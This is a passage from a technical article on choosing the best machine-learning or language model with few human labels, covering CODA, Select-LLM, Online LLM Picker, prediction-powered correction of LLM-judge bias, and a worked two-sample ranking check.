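3. For each unlabelled item, work out how every possible label would change those probabilities. Ask a person to label the item that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.
4. Update every model's error table with the new label, and return to step 2.

Step 2 treats each model's accuracy as uncertain. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability density for model $k$ having accuracy $x$, and $F_l(x)$ is the probability that model $l$'s accuracy is at most $x$, then

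$$P(k \text{ is best}) = \int_0^1 f_k(x)\prod_{l \ne k}F_l(x)\,dx.$$

Step 3 measures uncertainty by the entropy $H$ of these probabilities. The expected gain from labelling an item is

$$H(P) - \sum_c \pi_c H(P^c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the estimated probability that the item belongs to class $c$, and $P^c$ is what the probabilities would become if it did. If two models are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 1 bit. An item whose label would shift the odds to 80–20 one way or the other has an expected gain of 0.28 bits.

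One label can inform CODA about many items. If a model mistakes a fox for a dog, its estimated accuracy falls for all foxes. But by default, each label adds only 0.01 to one count in each model's table, so 100 labels add a total of 1 to each table. The default assumption alone starts every class with a count of 4, so the starting assumptions keep a strong influence, whether they are right or wrong.

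### Where CODA saves labels and where it fails

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text classification tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 labels on over 80%. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 tasks. The starting beliefs from step 1, which use no labels, matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 tasks.

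The table shows the average selection regret over the first 100 labels, in percentage points, for CODA and two simpler methods. One labels random items, and the other always labels the item on which the models' combined prediction is most uncertain.

| Task | Random items | Most uncertain items | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, after training on paintings | 3.65 | 2.24 | 0.02 |
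| Wildlife photographs | 2.87 | 3.80 | 2.02 |
| Tumours in tissue images | 1.75 | 3.12 | 2.89 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 1.41 | 0.13 | 3.19 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 3.68 | 1.70 | 22.27 |

Labelling the most uncertain items beat random labelling on only 12 of the 26 tasks. The model that does best on the most confusing items is not always the best overall, so someone who labels disagreements by hand should choose them at random.

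On CoLA, CODA's choice after 50 labels was 0.4 points worse than the best model, but after 100 labels it was 56 points worse. CODA had overestimated how balanced the two classes were and switched to a model that labelled every sentence ungrammatical. A similar error hurt it on CivilComments, where the best model was 98% accurate on the common class but 54% accurate on the rare one. CODA did well on some other unbalanced datasets, though. A small random sample of labelled examples, kept separate from the labels CODA requests, would expose a choice as bad as the one on CoLA.

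### Few-label selection for language models

CODA needs a fixed list of classes. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend active selection to written answers with a method called Select-LLM. It keeps a probability $P_j$ that each model $j$ is the best, and asks a person for the correct answer to the question with the lowest value of

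$$\sum_j\sum_k P_jP_k\,s_{jk},$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the answers of models $j$ and $k$. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.45 and C has 0.10, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. A question on which only C differs scores 0.82, while one on which only B differs scores 0.505. Select-LLM therefore asks about the question that separates the two leading candidates. It then raises the probabilities of the models whose answers were closest to the correct one.

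In tests on 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to identify the best model reliably. But stopping early can be risky. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, when Select-LLM had enough labels to pick the best model in 70% of trials, the model it picked in the worst 5% of trials scored at least 14.4% below the best. When the same number of labels went to randomly chosen problems, the figure was 2.4%. Durmazkeser and colleagues leave the development of a stopping rule to future work, so a user has to guess when to stop.

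A company that receives questions one at a time has to decide immediately whether to label each one. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes Online LLM Picker for this setting. The method is more likely to request a label when the models' answers vary and when the best model is still uncertain. To correct for this uneven sampling, it counts a label ten times if the chance of requesting that label was 10%.

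In tests on ten datasets with over 130 models, Online LLM Picker needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best alternative. When the chosen model had to score within 1% of the best model, it saved labels on nine of the ten datasets. When the margin was 2.5%, it saved labels on only five, made no difference on three and needed more labels on two. Random or other simple sampling may be enough for a user who can accept a slightly worse model.

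*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also carefully chooses which examples to label, but does so to estimate one model's error. When Kay and colleagues applied an earlier version of active testing to all the candidates at once, it had higher regret than CODA on 21 of the 26 tasks.

### Correcting machine-made labels

A user may have thousands of machine-made labels, such as a language model's verdicts on whether answers are right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct their bias with a small human-labelled sample. Let $f$ be a machine label and $y$ a human one, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The corrected accuracy is

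$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

The first average covers the $N$ answers that have only machine labels. The second, called the rectifier, covers the $n$ answers that have both kinds of label and measures how much the machine labels overstate accuracy.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers to 5,000 questions. On another 200, the judge accepts 82% and people accept 74%. The judge is 8 points too generous, so the corrected accuracy is 72%. The standard error is

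$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the machine labels and $\sigma_{f-y}^2$ the variance of their errors. For labels of this kind, the error variance is the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias, as follows from a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). If the judge was wrong on 10% of the 200 answers, the error variance is $0.10 - 0.08^2 = 0.0936$, and the 95% interval is 72% plus or minus 4.4 points. The human labels alone would give plus or minus 6.1 points, and matching the corrected interval would take about 385 of them.

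The correction does not always help. If a model is 95% accurate and the judge is wrong on 10% of its answers, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction helps most when a model is right about half the time and the judge is accurate.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two models by applying the correction to the difference between their scores on each input. It also gives the machine scores less weight when they are uninformative. With many unlabelled inputs, the share of human labels saved is about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the human and machine score differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only about 9%. A judge that easily distinguishes good answers from bad ones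 may therefore save few labels if it cannot tell which of two similar models did better on the same question.

Gao and colleagues tested this on machine translation. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% intervals for the gap between two systems contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. In simulations with few labels, however, the standard significance test reported false differences too often, and a permutation test was more reliable. Both systems should also answer the same inputs, because using different inputs raised the variance of comparisons based on human scores by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

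The same correction can turn a consistency score into an estimate of accuracy. Let $f$ be 1 when a model's answer is consistent, or when it matches the majority. The rectifier then estimates $w - r$, the gap between the unlabelled score and accuracy. This gap differs between models, so the user has to estimate it separately for each candidate.

### A check with two small samples

A practitioner who has narrowed the choice to two models can check the ranking as follows:

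1. Run both models several times on every question, and record each model's most common answer.
2. Divide the questions into those on which the models agree and those on which they disagree.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, and have a person label it without seeing which model gave which answer.
4. Use the disputed sample to estimate the gap in accuracy, and the agreed sample to estimate how often both models make the same mistake.

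In this invented example, the models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions.

| Group | Questions | Labelled | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 800 | 50 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Disputed | 200 | 100 | 0 | 62 | 30 | 8 |

The estimated gap is $0.2 \times (0.62 - 0.30) = 6.4$ percentage points in A's favour, plus or minus about 3.5. If the interval had included zero, the user could have labelled more disputed questions or taken the cheaper model. The estimated accuracies are $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.62 = 82.8\%$ for A and 76.4% for B.

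The repeated runs show which wrong answers are consistent errors. A model's total of these errors should count each agreed question 16 times and each disputed one twice, because the samples include a smaller share of the agreed questions. If B repeats far more of its wrong answers than A does, self-agreement probably overrates B.

Labelling a sample of the answers on which both models agree can show that neither model is good enough. Here, 12% of the 50 sampled answers are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 24%. At a 12% error rate, both models would give the same wrong answer to about 96 of the 1,000 questions, so the user would get those errors whichever model they chose. Even if all 50 answers had been right, the true error rate could still have been nearly 6%.
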